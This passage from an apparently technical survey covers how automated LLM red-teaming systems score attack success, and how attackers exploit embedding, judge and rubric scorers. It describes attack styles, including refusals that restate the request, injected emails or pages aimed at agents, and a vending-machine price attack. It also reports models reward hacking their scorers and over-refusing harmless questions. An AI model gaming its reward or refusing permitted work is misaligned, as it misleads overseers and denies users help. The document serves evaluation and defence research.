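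Embeddings can also understate diversity. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human-written essays with a similar number written by language models on the same topics. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the average distance between essays was almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for the models. With an encoder trained to represent writing style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models. A red-teamer that used only the first encoder would get little credit for finding new styles of attack on a familiar topic.

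Human ratings give another reason for caution, though they are of short stories, not red-team attacks. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated the diversity of each set of five stories. A learned diversity measure matched their ranking of the story-writing methods better than cosine distance did. The ratings may partly reflect quality, since people may rate a set of bad stories low on diversity even if the stories differ.

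Embedding distance is more informative when the attacker has no incentive to raise it. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded an attacker only for success and measured diversity separately with bge-large-en-v1.5. After 24 updates, the average distance between attacks on the same behaviour fell to 61–63% of its original value in all three runs. The success rate against the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

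Tava also used embeddings to sort successful attacks into seven strategies, and labeled an attack "Other" if its cosine similarity to every strategy description was below 0.25. Unrelated texts often score 0.4 to 0.5 with encoders of this family, so few attacks would have been labeled "Other", even if they used a strategy that wasn't on the list.

### Safety training on false successes

Developers can use successful attacks to train the target, which carries the scorer's errors into the model. In Tava's experiment, the attacker and target trained in turn for 12 rounds. Each attack that the HarmBench classifier judged successful became a training example that taught the target to prefer a short refusal to its original reply. Each round used up to 64 of these examples and up to 32 harmless requests that the target should still answer.

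At 27% precision, about 47 of those 64 examples would be false positives. The bakery's chatbot would learn to replace harmless replies about butter with short refusals. It might then refuse to tell a customer with a milk allergy whether the cake contains butter.

Tava found little of this damage. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 3.6, 0 and 1.8 percentage points in the three runs. But the test had only 56 such requests, so that means two, zero and one additional refusals. The requests also came from a general collection of instructions, whereas over-refusal would be more likely on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as how to store a gun safely.

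Such training can also make the target look safer than it is. Suppose the bakery's chatbot still leaks the recipe in 2% of attempts but learns to give only short refusals, which lowers the scorer's false-positive rate from 5% to zero. The reported ASR falls by nearly three-quarters, from 6.7% to 1.8%, even though the training prevented no leaks.

### When a noisy score is good enough

A noisy scorer can still rank targets correctly. The formula for the expected ASR can be rewritten as

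$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\phi+(\eta-\phi)\pi$$

If $\eta$ is greater than $\phi$, and both are the same for every target, a target with more real successes has a higher expected ASR. The gaps between targets shrink, though, so a study needs more attempts to measure them.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) defend their benchmark partly on these grounds. On a set of human-labelled replies, their automatic evaluator missed 16.4% of the violations and flagged 37.9% of the safe replies. They advise against treating the absolute rates as precise, but consider the evaluator stable enough for relative grades. They also warn that errors may differ between systems, attacks and types of harm, and so may not cancel.

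Their grades depend on the ratio of each system's violation rate to a reference system's, which is distorted even by a false-positive rate that is the same for both systems. A ratio of 3 or more means a grade of "Poor", and a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 means "Good". Suppose the true violation rate is 4% for a system and 1% for the reference. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the measured rates are 8.4% and 5.85%. The measured ratio is then 1.4 instead of 4, so the system gets "Good" when it should get "Poor".

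The benchmark's figures also show that error rates don't transfer easily from one set of replies to another. If the evaluator had flagged 37.9% of safe replies in the benchmark, as it did on the labelled set, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all replies, even if every reply were safe. It flagged only 18.65% of replies to attacks and 11.08% of replies to unmodified requests, so its false-positive rate in the benchmark must have been much lower. Correcting the published results with the labelled set's error rates would give a negative rate of violations.

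A scorer needs less accuracy to guide a search than to report a rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studied systems that generate up to $N$ candidates and use an imperfect checker to accept one. False positives lower the chance of ending with a correct candidate by at most $N$ times the false-positive rate. With 20 candidates and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most two percentage points, so the checker works almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong answer. With 150 candidates and a false-positive rate of 1%, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so it puts no useful limit on the loss.

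A noisy scorer is most useful when people check what it finds. With the error rates from the start of this section, the bakery would have to read about 50 randomly chosen replies to find a leak, but only about four of those the scorer counted as leaks. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming is often used to show that a failure exists, and for that purpose one confirmed leak is enough. The scorer helps less if the attacker learns to produce its false positives, because more of the replies it counts will then be harmless.

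## How can one tell that a red-teamer is exploiting its scorer?

To tell whether an attacker has learned what its scorer overrates, an auditor needs evidence that was not used in the attacker's search, such as ratings from an independent judge, human labels, and scores for texts whose harmfulness is known.

It makes sense to begin with tests that can reveal a problem and then use those that can explain it. Researchers have tried some of these tests on red-teaming systems. Others come from neighbouring fields or are only proposals.

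### Rescore the whole search

The input is a random sample of replies from every stage of the search, including replies that the scorer rejected. The system therefore has to save each reply as it runs, along with the prompt, the cosine similarity and the attempt number. A log of only the winning replies isn't enough, because they all have high scores by definition.

An independent judge rates the sample without seeing the cosines or the stage. The auditor then averages the cosines and the ratings within each stage. The main warning sign is an average cosine that rises from stage to stage while the average rating stays flat or falls.

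Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured curves of this kind in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward depended only on whether the response contained a refusal phrase and whether the question was labelled risky. Refusing a risky question earned 6 points more than answering it, but answering a harmless question earned only 3 points more than refusing it. A model that can't tell risky questions from harmless ones therefore scores highest on average by refusing whenever its estimated chance of risk is above one third.

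A much larger model that was not used in the training judged replies from before and after training on a scale from 0 to 10. For the smallest trained model, with 2 billion parameters, the reward rose throughout training while the average quality of its replies fell by 0.98 points. The judge classed 42.6% of the final replies as reward hacking, a category that included needless refusals.

The average rating can rise even when many replies get worse, so an auditor should also count how many ratings fell. With a better reward that also compared the reply's words with a reference answer, the replies of a model with 32 billion parameters improved by 0.22 points on average, but 26.4% of them got worse.

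A proxy that rises faster than the independent measure is weaker evidence of exploitation than one that rises while the independent measure falls. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only the format of answers about charts, the reward grew to 4.7 times its starting value and accuracy to 1.1 times. The reward was clearly a poor guide to accuracy, but accuracy didn't fall, and the size of the gap depends partly on how the designer scaled the reward.

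They also propose a figure called the newly rewarded failure rate, which looks only at cases where the reward prefers the new reply to the old one:

$$\text{NRFR}=\Pr[\text{hacking}\mid r(y_{\text{new}})>r(y_{\text{old}})]$$

If this share exceeds the share of hacking among all new replies, they conclude that training is creating failures. That conclusion needs a control, because if the reward is too high for bad replies, the higher-scoring of any two replies is more likely to be bad, even when both come from an untrained model. An auditor could compute the same figure for two batches of replies from before training and check whether it rose after training.

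Rescoring misses any error that the independent judge shares with the scorer. In this study the judge and the trained models belonged to the same Qwen family, and people didn't check the verdicts at scale.

An auditor without a second judge can still keep some goals out of the search. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, raises a warning whenever the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones. This catches an optimiser that memorises its cases, but it may miss a trick that works on any case. In one of Wahi's systems, which reviewed contracts, an optimiser learned to wrap every explanation in vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects. This wrapping would probably have raised the held-out pass rate too.

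Researchers have done parts of this test. For example, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge their final results. Plotting a full set of curves for an attacker trained on cosine similarity is still a proposal.

### Label a random sample

People should label a random sample of the replies counted as successes at each stage, because the independent judge may be wrong as well. The labellers need a written definition of success and shouldn't see the score or the stage.

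If a share $p$ of $n$ labelled successes are real, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 labels and a precision of 50%, the margin of error is ±7 percentage points. If the labels are split evenly over four stages, the margin for each stage is ±14 points, so only large changes would be visible.

The overall precision is the average of each stage's precision, weighted by how many successes the scorer counted in that stage. Without the weights, an early stage with few counted successes but high precision would make the whole search look more precise than it was.

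Falling precision is a warning, but the attacker may be producing more false successes or real successes may have become rarer. The false-positive rate distinguishes these causes because it depends only on the harmless replies. If it rises during the search, the attacker is moving towards replies that the scorer misjudges.

The margin of error also depends on the labels being independent, which is doubtful if the attacker keeps repeating one trick. Suppose the 200 labels consist of 10 replies for each of 20 goals, and the labels within a goal have a correlation of 0.3. A standard correction divides the number of labels by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of labels per goal and $\rho$ is the correlation. The 200 labels are equivalent to $200/(1+9\times0.3)=54$ independent ones, and the margin grows from 7 points to 13.

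The auditor should also sample rejected attempts, because any harmful replies the scorer missed will be among them. Wahi describes a judge that failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase, and a judge could reject a recipe told as a rhyme for the same reason. If a random sample of 300 rejected replies contains no leaks, the leak rate is probably below 1%, but a search that rejected 9,000 replies could still have missed close to 90.

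Labels are only as good as the labellers' knowledge. Someone who doesn't bake can't tell a working recipe from one with the wrong amounts.

This test has been used in red-teaming before, mostly with scorers that are language models. Liu and colleagues, for example, reviewed 274 successes, but they chose those cases because they looked wrong, so the result doesn't measure overall precision.

Including an impossible goal can expose false successes without anyone having to label them. Wahi's test suites came to include cases that no system could pass without cheating, the first of them by accident. One system scored 100% on 47 cases, including the impossible one, because it was reading stored answers. It scored 68.1% in a sealed environment. The bakery could similarly add a reference recipe for a second cake that the chatbot has no information about. Any "leak" of that recipe would almost certainly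 be a false success. This is harder to do for general harms, because the chatbot may already have the dangerous information.

### Edit the scored text

An auditor can test the scorer directly by taking replies that people have confirmed as harmful, changing one thing in each, and scoring them again.

| Edit | Example | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The recipe in other words | Stay about the same |
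| Negate | "Exercise every day" becomes "Don't exercise every day" | Fall, if the goal was to urge exercise |
| Remove the useful content but keep the topic | A history of harbour cake with no ingredients or steps | Fall |
| Replace with a refusal that restates the request | "I can't tell you how much butter goes into harbour cake" | Fall |

For a reply $u$, its edited version $u'$ and the reference answer $\hat u$, the change in score is

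$$\Delta=\cos(\phi(u'),\phi(\hat u))-\cos(\phi(u),\phi(\hat u))$$

The auditor also counts how many of the harmless versions still pass the threshold, and how often a harmless version scores above the paraphrase of the same reply. The red-teamer may be exploiting its scorer if many harmless versions pass, or if paraphrasing lowers the score as much as removing the harm does.

A person has to confirm that each edit had its intended effect. Negation is a poor test for the bakery, for instance, because a reply that says not to add 200 grams of butter still reveals the amount. The edits should also change similar numbers of words. Otherwise, as Frias found with reversals and restatements, the comparison may only measure how much of the wording changed.

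*RubricRobustness* offers a template for such tests. It alters answers that an automatic grader has already scored, by reversing statements, deleting parts or adding irrelevant text, and has the grader score them again.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tried similar edits on four language-model judges, using replies to HarmBench and to FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse and national security. One edit reversed the correct verdict while keeping the topic and structure, and the others changed only the wording, layout or length. The judges did fairly well on both benchmarks, better than at grading school essays. But each test used only ten replies per benchmark, so a judge that got all ten right could still be wrong on about a quarter of replies.

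In a third safety test, Dev and colleagues edited records of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 11 of the 16 records edited to introduce violations and 15 of the 16 edited to bring the agents' behaviour into line. People had to correct 14 of the 16 records with added violations before the test, partly because the model that wrote the edits had safety training.

An audit needs edits that should change the score as well as edits that shouldn't. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, and found them much better at ignoring irrelevant changes than at detecting relevant ones. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found the same imbalance in two reward models that score the steps of a solution. Rephrasing a solution barely changed either model's score, so both would have passed an audit that used only paraphrases. When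 the researchers paired solutions with the wrong questions, one model's score typically fell by about 0.8, while the other's often hardly moved.

The independent judge should face the same tests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 medical conversations and their replies fixed and reversed the judge's criterion. The verdict should have flipped each time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of one model's replies and 32.2% of another's. An auditor who replaced an embedding scorer with such a judge might gain very little.

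With controlled edits, an auditor can find only the errors they think to test for. For example, the translation scorer that Amrhein and Sennrich studied did well in direct comparisons but still chose poor translations from a large pool. The auditor should therefore also edit successes from late in the search, where unusual texts are most likely. Dev and colleagues have shown that controlled edits are practical for testing safety judges, but using them to audit an embedding scorer inside a red-teaming search is still a proposal.

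### Change the encoder

Next, the auditor scores the saved replies and reference answers with a second encoder, ideally one trained on different kinds of pairs. Truong and colleagues' negation-trained version of all-mpnet-base-v2 is one option.

Each encoder needs its own threshold. The auditor can set the second encoder's threshold so that both encoders count the same number of successes at the start of the search. If the second encoder counts far fewer successes than the first at the end, the attacker has probably adapted to the first encoder.

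The auditor can also keep the original encoder and subtract the mean embedding. If this removes most of the late gain, the replies were drifting towards the direction that all embeddings share, perhaps by getting longer. The mean should come from a broad collection of ordinary replies, because subtracting the mean of the search's successful replies would remove whatever they have in common, which could be the harm itself. Even with a good mean, subtraction can exaggerate small differences between bland texts, as it did with Liu and Shu's short stories.

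A success that passes both checks may still be false, because most encoders weight topic more heavily than stance. The test is best at finding quirks of a single encoder.

Chen and colleagues changed the encoder and showed that an attacker could learn from either one. They didn't show whether successes found with one encoder would also have counted with the other. The audit is a proposal to check this by rescoring a finished search with a different encoder.

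### Trace the score to words

If the earlier tests reveal a problem, attribution can help explain it. The simplest method is to delete one sentence of the reply at a time and see how much the cosine similarity drops. If the score depends mainly on sentences that repeat the request, the scorer is probably rewarding the topic.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, developed a more exact method for models that compare two texts. It starts from a neutral input, moves gradually towards each real text, and adds up how sensitive the embedding is along the way. The result is a table $A$ with one number for every pair of tokens, one from each text, and these numbers add up to the similarity score $s$:

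$$s=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}$$

In one example, the method shows that the encoder matched "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other. For the bakery, it could show whether a reply scores highly for its quantities or just for the word "butter".

For the exact version, the auditor must modify and retrain the encoder and replace cosine similarity with a dot product of embeddings. The best modified encoder lost only 1.7 points on a standard similarity test, but it is no longer quite the same scorer that the attacker faced. An approximate version works on unmodified encoders, and *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) reports that the two versions agree reasonably well.

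A short list of the strongest pairs can mislead. In Möller and colleagues' tests, the top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but the share varied enormously between examples. They needed at least 78% of the pairs to approximate the score reliably. They also stress that the method shows which pairs matter but not why.

The auditor should scan for anomalous tokens before the search begins, since the scan needs only the encoder. The auditor can run a detector such as the one for sticky tokens, then check whether any flagged token becomes more common among the counted successes. A clean scan does not rule out errors that ordinary prose can trigger. Attribution and token scans are existing tools for studying encoders, but using them to audit a red-teamer is a proposal.

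### When scorers agree

Asking several judges to vote is not a reliable substitute for most of these checks, because a panel loses value when its judges share mistakes, as they did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the loss with the same correction that applies to repeated labels. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they carry about as much information as

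$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4.

The judges in that study chose the better of two replies. On a dataset about safety, the three leading models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding three Gemini models and five small open ones raised the majority's accuracy to 71.3%. A more varied panel isn't always more accurate, however. On more general data, the larger group scored 91.5%, slightly below the 93.3% of the three leading models alone.

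*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found something similar on a different task. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), so requiring a unanimous vote would not have caught any of those errors. If the judges' errors had been independent, less than one such item would have been expected.

An embedding scorer and a language-model judge work differently, so their errors may overlap less than those of two language models. An auditor can check this by using the human labels to find the scorer's false successes, then counting how many of them the judge also accepts. If the judge rejects half of the successes the scorer counted, at least one of the two is badly wrong. Agreement is less informative, because both could be right or both could be wrong.

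### A judge that steered the search

The problem is worse if the same judge guided the search. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 100% on 36 models. A single judge, Qwen3-8B, scored the attempts, and the search stopped as soon as it accepted a reply. The reported rate is also based on that judge's verdicts.

Suppose such a search ends with one accepted reply for each of 100 behaviours, and 40 of those replies are harmless. If the same judge scores them again, it will accept nearly all of them, because the search continued until this judge accepted a reply. A second judge that shares 80% of the first one's errors would reject only 8 of the 40. The false-discovery rate, which is 1 minus the precision, would then appear to be 8% instead of 40%.

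Alotaibi and Ahmed rescored their accepted replies with the grading instructions of two benchmarks and found no false successes, but they concede that this "cannot bound the false-discovery rate" of a search that the judge had steered. They also didn't use the benchmarks' own judges, which weakens the check further. They propose using human labels and a judge kept out of the search entirely, but haven't done so yet.

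They also compared their judge with GPT-4 on 365 saved replies, but the results are less reassuring than they suggest. Their text describes Qwen3-8B as the stricter judge. But according to the caption of the disagreement table, Qwen3-8B accepted 237 replies, of which GPT-4 rejected 54, while GPT-4 accepted only 6 that Qwen3-8B rejected. The caption is probably right, because they drew the sample so that about 70% of the replies would be successes, and 237 out of 365 is 65%. If so, GPT-4 would reject 23% of the replies that Qwen3-8B counted as successes. GPT-4 may be wrong about some of them, but the result does not support a success rate of 100%.

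### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that the bakery runs a search of 10,000 attempts with a cosine threshold of 0.7. The scorer counts 1,800 leaks, for an ASR of 18%. The auditor divides the search into four stages of 2,500 attempts, has an independent judge rate every reply, and asks people to label 50 of the counted leaks from each stage.

| Stage | Average cosine | Counted by the scorer | Leaks according to the judge | Real leaks among 50 labelled | Estimated real leaks among those counted |
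|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 100 | 75 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 250 | 100 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 550 | 100 | 8 | 88 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 900 | 75 | 3 | 54 |

The main warning sign is that the scorer's count of successes grows ninefold while the judge's count ends where it began. The labels support the judge. Of the 200 labelled successes, 56 (28%) are real, but this overstates the overall precision because most of the counted successes come from the later stages, where precision is lowest. Weighting by stage gives an estimated 277 real leaks among the 1,800 counted successes, a precision of 15%, plus or minus 5 points.

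The auditor also labels 200 of the 8,200 rejected replies and finds two leaks. That suggests about 82 missed leaks, although the 95% interval is about 10 to 290. The best estimate of the true ASR is therefore (277 + 82)/10,000, or 3.6%.

Rare leaks alone can't explain the low precision, because the scorer's false-positive rate also rose. In the first stage, the scorer wrongly counted about 40 of some 2,400 harmless replies as leaks (1.7%). In the last stage, it wrongly counted about 846 of a similar number (35%). The target and the scorer stayed the same, so the attacker must have changed what the chatbot writes.

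To find out how, the auditor edits 40 confirmed leaks:

| Version | Average cosine | Still above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 40 of 40 |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 38 of 40 |
| Same topic, no recipe | 0.76 | 30 of 40 |
| Refusal that restates the request | 0.78 | 32 of 40 |

The scorer accepts most refusals that restate the request. It made few of these errors in the first stage only because the chatbot seldom wrote such refusals.

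When the auditor subtracts the mean and resets the threshold to give 100 successes in the first stage, the last stage's count falls only from 900 to 850, so the shared direction explains little. With a second encoder, and its threshold set the same way, the count is 400. More than half of the late successes therefore depended on the first encoder, but 400 is still over seven times the estimated number of real leaks. Even with the second encoder alone, the search would have seemed to get four times better at finding leaks.

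Finally, the auditor takes the false successes from the last stage and deletes the sentences that repeat the request. This lowers the average cosine from 0.76 to 0.55, well below the threshold. The attacker has learned to ask questions that make the chatbot describe in detail the information it is refusing to reveal.

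## Which scoring designs reduce the problem?

The scorer in the bakery's audit counted most refusals that restated the request as successes. The bakery could repair the embedding, replace it, or stop using it to judge success. Each option removes some errors and leaves others for an attacker to find.

### Repairing the embedding

The re-weighting that Cao used to make negation count for more needs triplets, each made up of a text $T$, a paraphrase $P$ and a negated version $N$. A cosine is a sum with one term per entry, so each entry $k$ has a measurable share in placing the paraphrase closer than the negation:

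$$v^k=\frac{T^kP^k}{\|T\|\,\|P\|}-\frac{T^kN^k}{\|T\|\,\|N\|}$$

Cao averages $v^k$ over all the triplets and divides by the largest average, which gives $\bar v^k$. The weight of entry $k$ is then

$$w^k=\frac{e^{a\bar v^k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar v^j}}$$

where $a$ sets how strongly to favour the useful entries. With $a=0$ all the weights are equal and the result is the ordinary cosine. Otherwise, the scorer multiplies each embedding by the weights, entry by entry, before it computes the cosine.

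Suppose there is only one triplet, with the text at (2, 2, 1), its paraphrase at (2, 0, 1) and its negation at (2, 2, −1). The negation has a higher cosine with the text than the paraphrase does, 0.78 against 0.75. With $a=1$ the weights are 0.38, 0.04 and 0.58, and the cosines become 0.27 for the negation and nearly 1 for the paraphrase. The negation scored higher before weighting because it shares the text's second entry, which the weights almost remove.

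Real gains are smaller, because one set of weights has to suit many texts. The average accuracy of eight encoders in choosing between a close paraphrase and a simple negation rose from 77.3% to 81.9%. For bge-large-en-v1.5, the default in Chen and colleagues' harm reward, it rose from 79.8% to 86.7%. Correlation with human similarity ratings fell slightly, from 86.6 to 85.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

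Weights learned from simple negations added only 2.4 points on Cao's harder test. The much larger gain came from weights learned on examples from that test. The bakery should therefore probably learn its weights from its own confirmed leaks, paraphrases of them and refusals, though nobody seems to have tried this. It would also need a new threshold, since the weights change every cosine similarity.

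Further training on negated and hedged text has a larger effect. Truong and colleagues retrained an encoder this way and raised its average on four negation benchmarks from 32.1 to 54.2. Its average over 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but the changes varied widely by task. Classification improved from 65.1 to 69.7, while clustering fell from 43.7 to 36.9 and search also got worse. A red-teamer that also uses embeddings to group its attacks should keep the original encoder for grouping.

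Adding hedged text to the negated training text mainly limits the damage to search. Training on negated text alone gave a slightly better negation average (55.6) than training on both, but it cut the search score on a smaller set of general tests from 48.5 to 30.9, while training on both cut it to 34.6. Training on hedged text alone didn't harm search or improve the negation average.

Neither repair targets fake recipes with the wrong quantities or safety advice on dangerous topics. Subtracting the mean embedding doesn't help with these cases either, because it mostly corrects the threshold. Both studies used fixed test sets, so an attacker that searches for the remaining errors could succeed more often than the accuracy figures suggest.

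### Letting another scorer decide

An automated red-teamer can use an embedding to guide its search and a separate method to determine which attempts succeed, as the systems of Chen and colleagues and of Zymet and colleagues do.

A designer can also use the embedding score as a first filter, since it takes little compute. Suppose the bakery has 10,000 replies, of which 200 are leaks, and the filter passes 90% of the leaks and 20% of everything else. A language-model judge then has to check only 2,140 replies. If it has the error rates of the GPT-4 judge from the first section, it accepts 156 leaks and 94 harmless replies, a precision of 62%. If it checked all 10,000, it would accept 174 leaks, with a precision of 27%. The gain in precision disappears if every harmless reply the judge would accept also passes the embedding filter.

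The embedding model has a still smaller role when it only measures variety after the search. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a paper from Microsoft, measures variety as the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal. When the researchers rewarded the attacker for less predictable wording, the distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34 and the ASR fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. They read a sample of the attacks and found that mostly the surface framing had changed. The embedding distance overstated the gain in variety, but it didn't affect which attacks counted as successful.

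### Rubrics with multiplied terms

The same researchers replaced similarity to a reference answer with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge scores separately. GPT-4.1 gives each reply three whole-number scores from 0 to 10, and the reward is

$$\mathcal A=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

Here $a$ is how well the reply matches the intent of the request, $c$ is how harmful its content is, and $d$ is how detailed it is. Because $a$ multiplies the rest, a reply that ignores the request earns nothing. The table compares this with a plain average of the three scores, for four invented replies from the bakery's chatbot:

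| Reply | $a$ | $c$ | $d$ | Reward | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full recipe | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| A different secret, told in detail | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0.57 |
| A chatty refusal | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| A long history of harbour cake | 7 | 0 | 9 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The last row shows a gap in the design. The history contains no recipe, yet it earns almost a third of the maximum, and a harmless reply with full marks for intent and detail would earn 0.5. Such a reply can't count as a complete success, because the system ends an attempt early only above 0.9, which requires a harm score of at least 9. But the attacker can still learn to ask for long, harmless answers. Multiplying all three terms would close the gap, but the attacker would have less to learn from before its first harmful reply.

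The Microsoft researchers measured success with HarmBench's classifier, which had no part in the training. This separation matters because GPT-4.1 was both the judge and the target during training. Against GPT-4.1, their larger attacker's attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 33.0% to 79.5% with one message per attack, and from 60.0% to 91.0% with up to five messages. Exploiting the training judge alone would probably not produce gains this large on a separate classifier.

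In longer conversations, their attacker often began to answer the harmful request itself instead of trying to make the target do so. Their system therefore also uses a rule-based program that sets the separate reward for the attacker's messages to zero when it detects signs of this, such as code blocks or numbered lists.

### Judges can be exploited too

Replacing an embedding with a language model moves the problem to the language model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured this outside red-teaming in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using a single judge to decide which rubric criteria each answer met. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models from different companies rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. The researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all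 three rejected it.

| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15% to 21% | Stayed at 19% to 28% |

The stronger judge was much harder to exploit but cost much more to run. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. In 21% of all cases where credit was wrongly given, the judge had checked only whether the answer was on the right topic, which is the main weakness of an embedding scorer. In another 33%, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. For example, if a bakery's rubric asked for "the ingredients and their amounts" in a single criterion, a judge might credit an answer that listed only the ingredients.

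Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. This imbalance plausibly explains the decline, though Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim that it does. A red-teaming rubric could therefore include criteria that a harmless reply fails, such as not being a refusal or a warning.

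*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length among the tricks that work on such judges, and mentions changing rubrics and negative criteria as partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly omitting part of the rubric at each training step, so that one fixed template can't satisfy the rubric every time. Padmakumar and colleagues' varied questions for each goal may have worked for a similar reason. These methods don't help if the judge makes the same mistake on every criterion.

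### Outcomes that code can check

A program can detect some failures without interpreting the reply. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, presents a collection of tasks built around such failures. In each task, a trusted instruction sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and an attacker writes a message to make the target break it. A short Python program then checks whether the reply breaks the rule. Other rules cover passwords, banned words and required formats. The researchers chose code because they consider language-model judges "prone to reward hacking", and they left out requests for disallowed content because code can't grade those objectively.

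Scoring code also needs testing. Guo and colleagues first required each checker to separate replies that should pass from replies that should fail. A faulty checker can still pass this test, so people then reviewed the tasks by hand. The target could also exploit the rules by refusing anything that mentioned a password, so Guo and colleagues added harmless tasks in which refusing counts as a failure.

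OpenAI extended these tasks to train GPT‑Red. It also built tasks in which the attacker alters an email, web page or file to make the AI agent reading it do something harmful, such as send out private data or delete a directory. Code and language-model checks enforce the rules of the exercise, and the attacker gets no reward if it breaks them. In a test on a real vending machine run by an AI agent, one goal was to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Checking the machine's price list is enough to tell whether that attack worked.

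Even so, the attackers found errors in the checkers. In one task, the rule banned emojis and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checker recorded a violation, although a person might well disagree. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. Among the human-written attacks in one evaluation of GPT-5.6, the only recorded success turned out to be a grading error.

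For harmful advice, OpenAI went back to a rubric that measures how close a reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. One filter rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and only ask for something like a translation. This deals with the replies that fooled Nguyen and colleagues' scorers by merely translating a request back into English. Another filter rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

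Code therefore works well for detecting secrets with a fixed form and actions that change a record, such as a payment or a deleted file. It can't determine whether advice is dangerous or a remark is demeaning. The bakery's case falls in between. The bakery could put an invented code word in its recipe and search every reply for it, with almost no false successes. But a chatbot that gave the recipe as a rhyme, without the code word, would be scored as safe.

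### Several scorers at once

An ensemble averages the scores of several scorers, so that an attacker can't succeed by fooling only one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that correlated errors limit the benefit of adding scorers, as they do with judges. If the errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, adding scorers can't reduce the variance of the average error below $\rho$ times that of a single scorer. In one of their tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, any number of similar models would be equivalent to at most 1.8 independent ones. The true equivalent number may be higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates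 that its nine language-model judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

Using several scorers helps little when the target is well defended. In the earlier example, four scorers equivalent to 1.5 independent ones would reduce the share of error in the winning score only from 96% to 94%.

Disagreement between scorers doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every scorer rates a chatty refusal 0.3 too high, the scores are the same as if the refusal were 0.3 more harmful. Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases without further assumptions, so an ensemble still needs outside evidence such as human labels.

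They also had up to five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The five together overstated the quality of the chosen answer much less than single models did, but the share of correct choices rose by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The ensemble picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the 32. More cautious rules, such as using the lowest of the five scores, weren't clearly better than using the average.

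In earlier work on training, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) similarly found that ensembles of reward models worked better than single ones, and that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made the same mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal version of this failure, in which training against an ensemble with a shared bias produces a model that optimizes for that bias.

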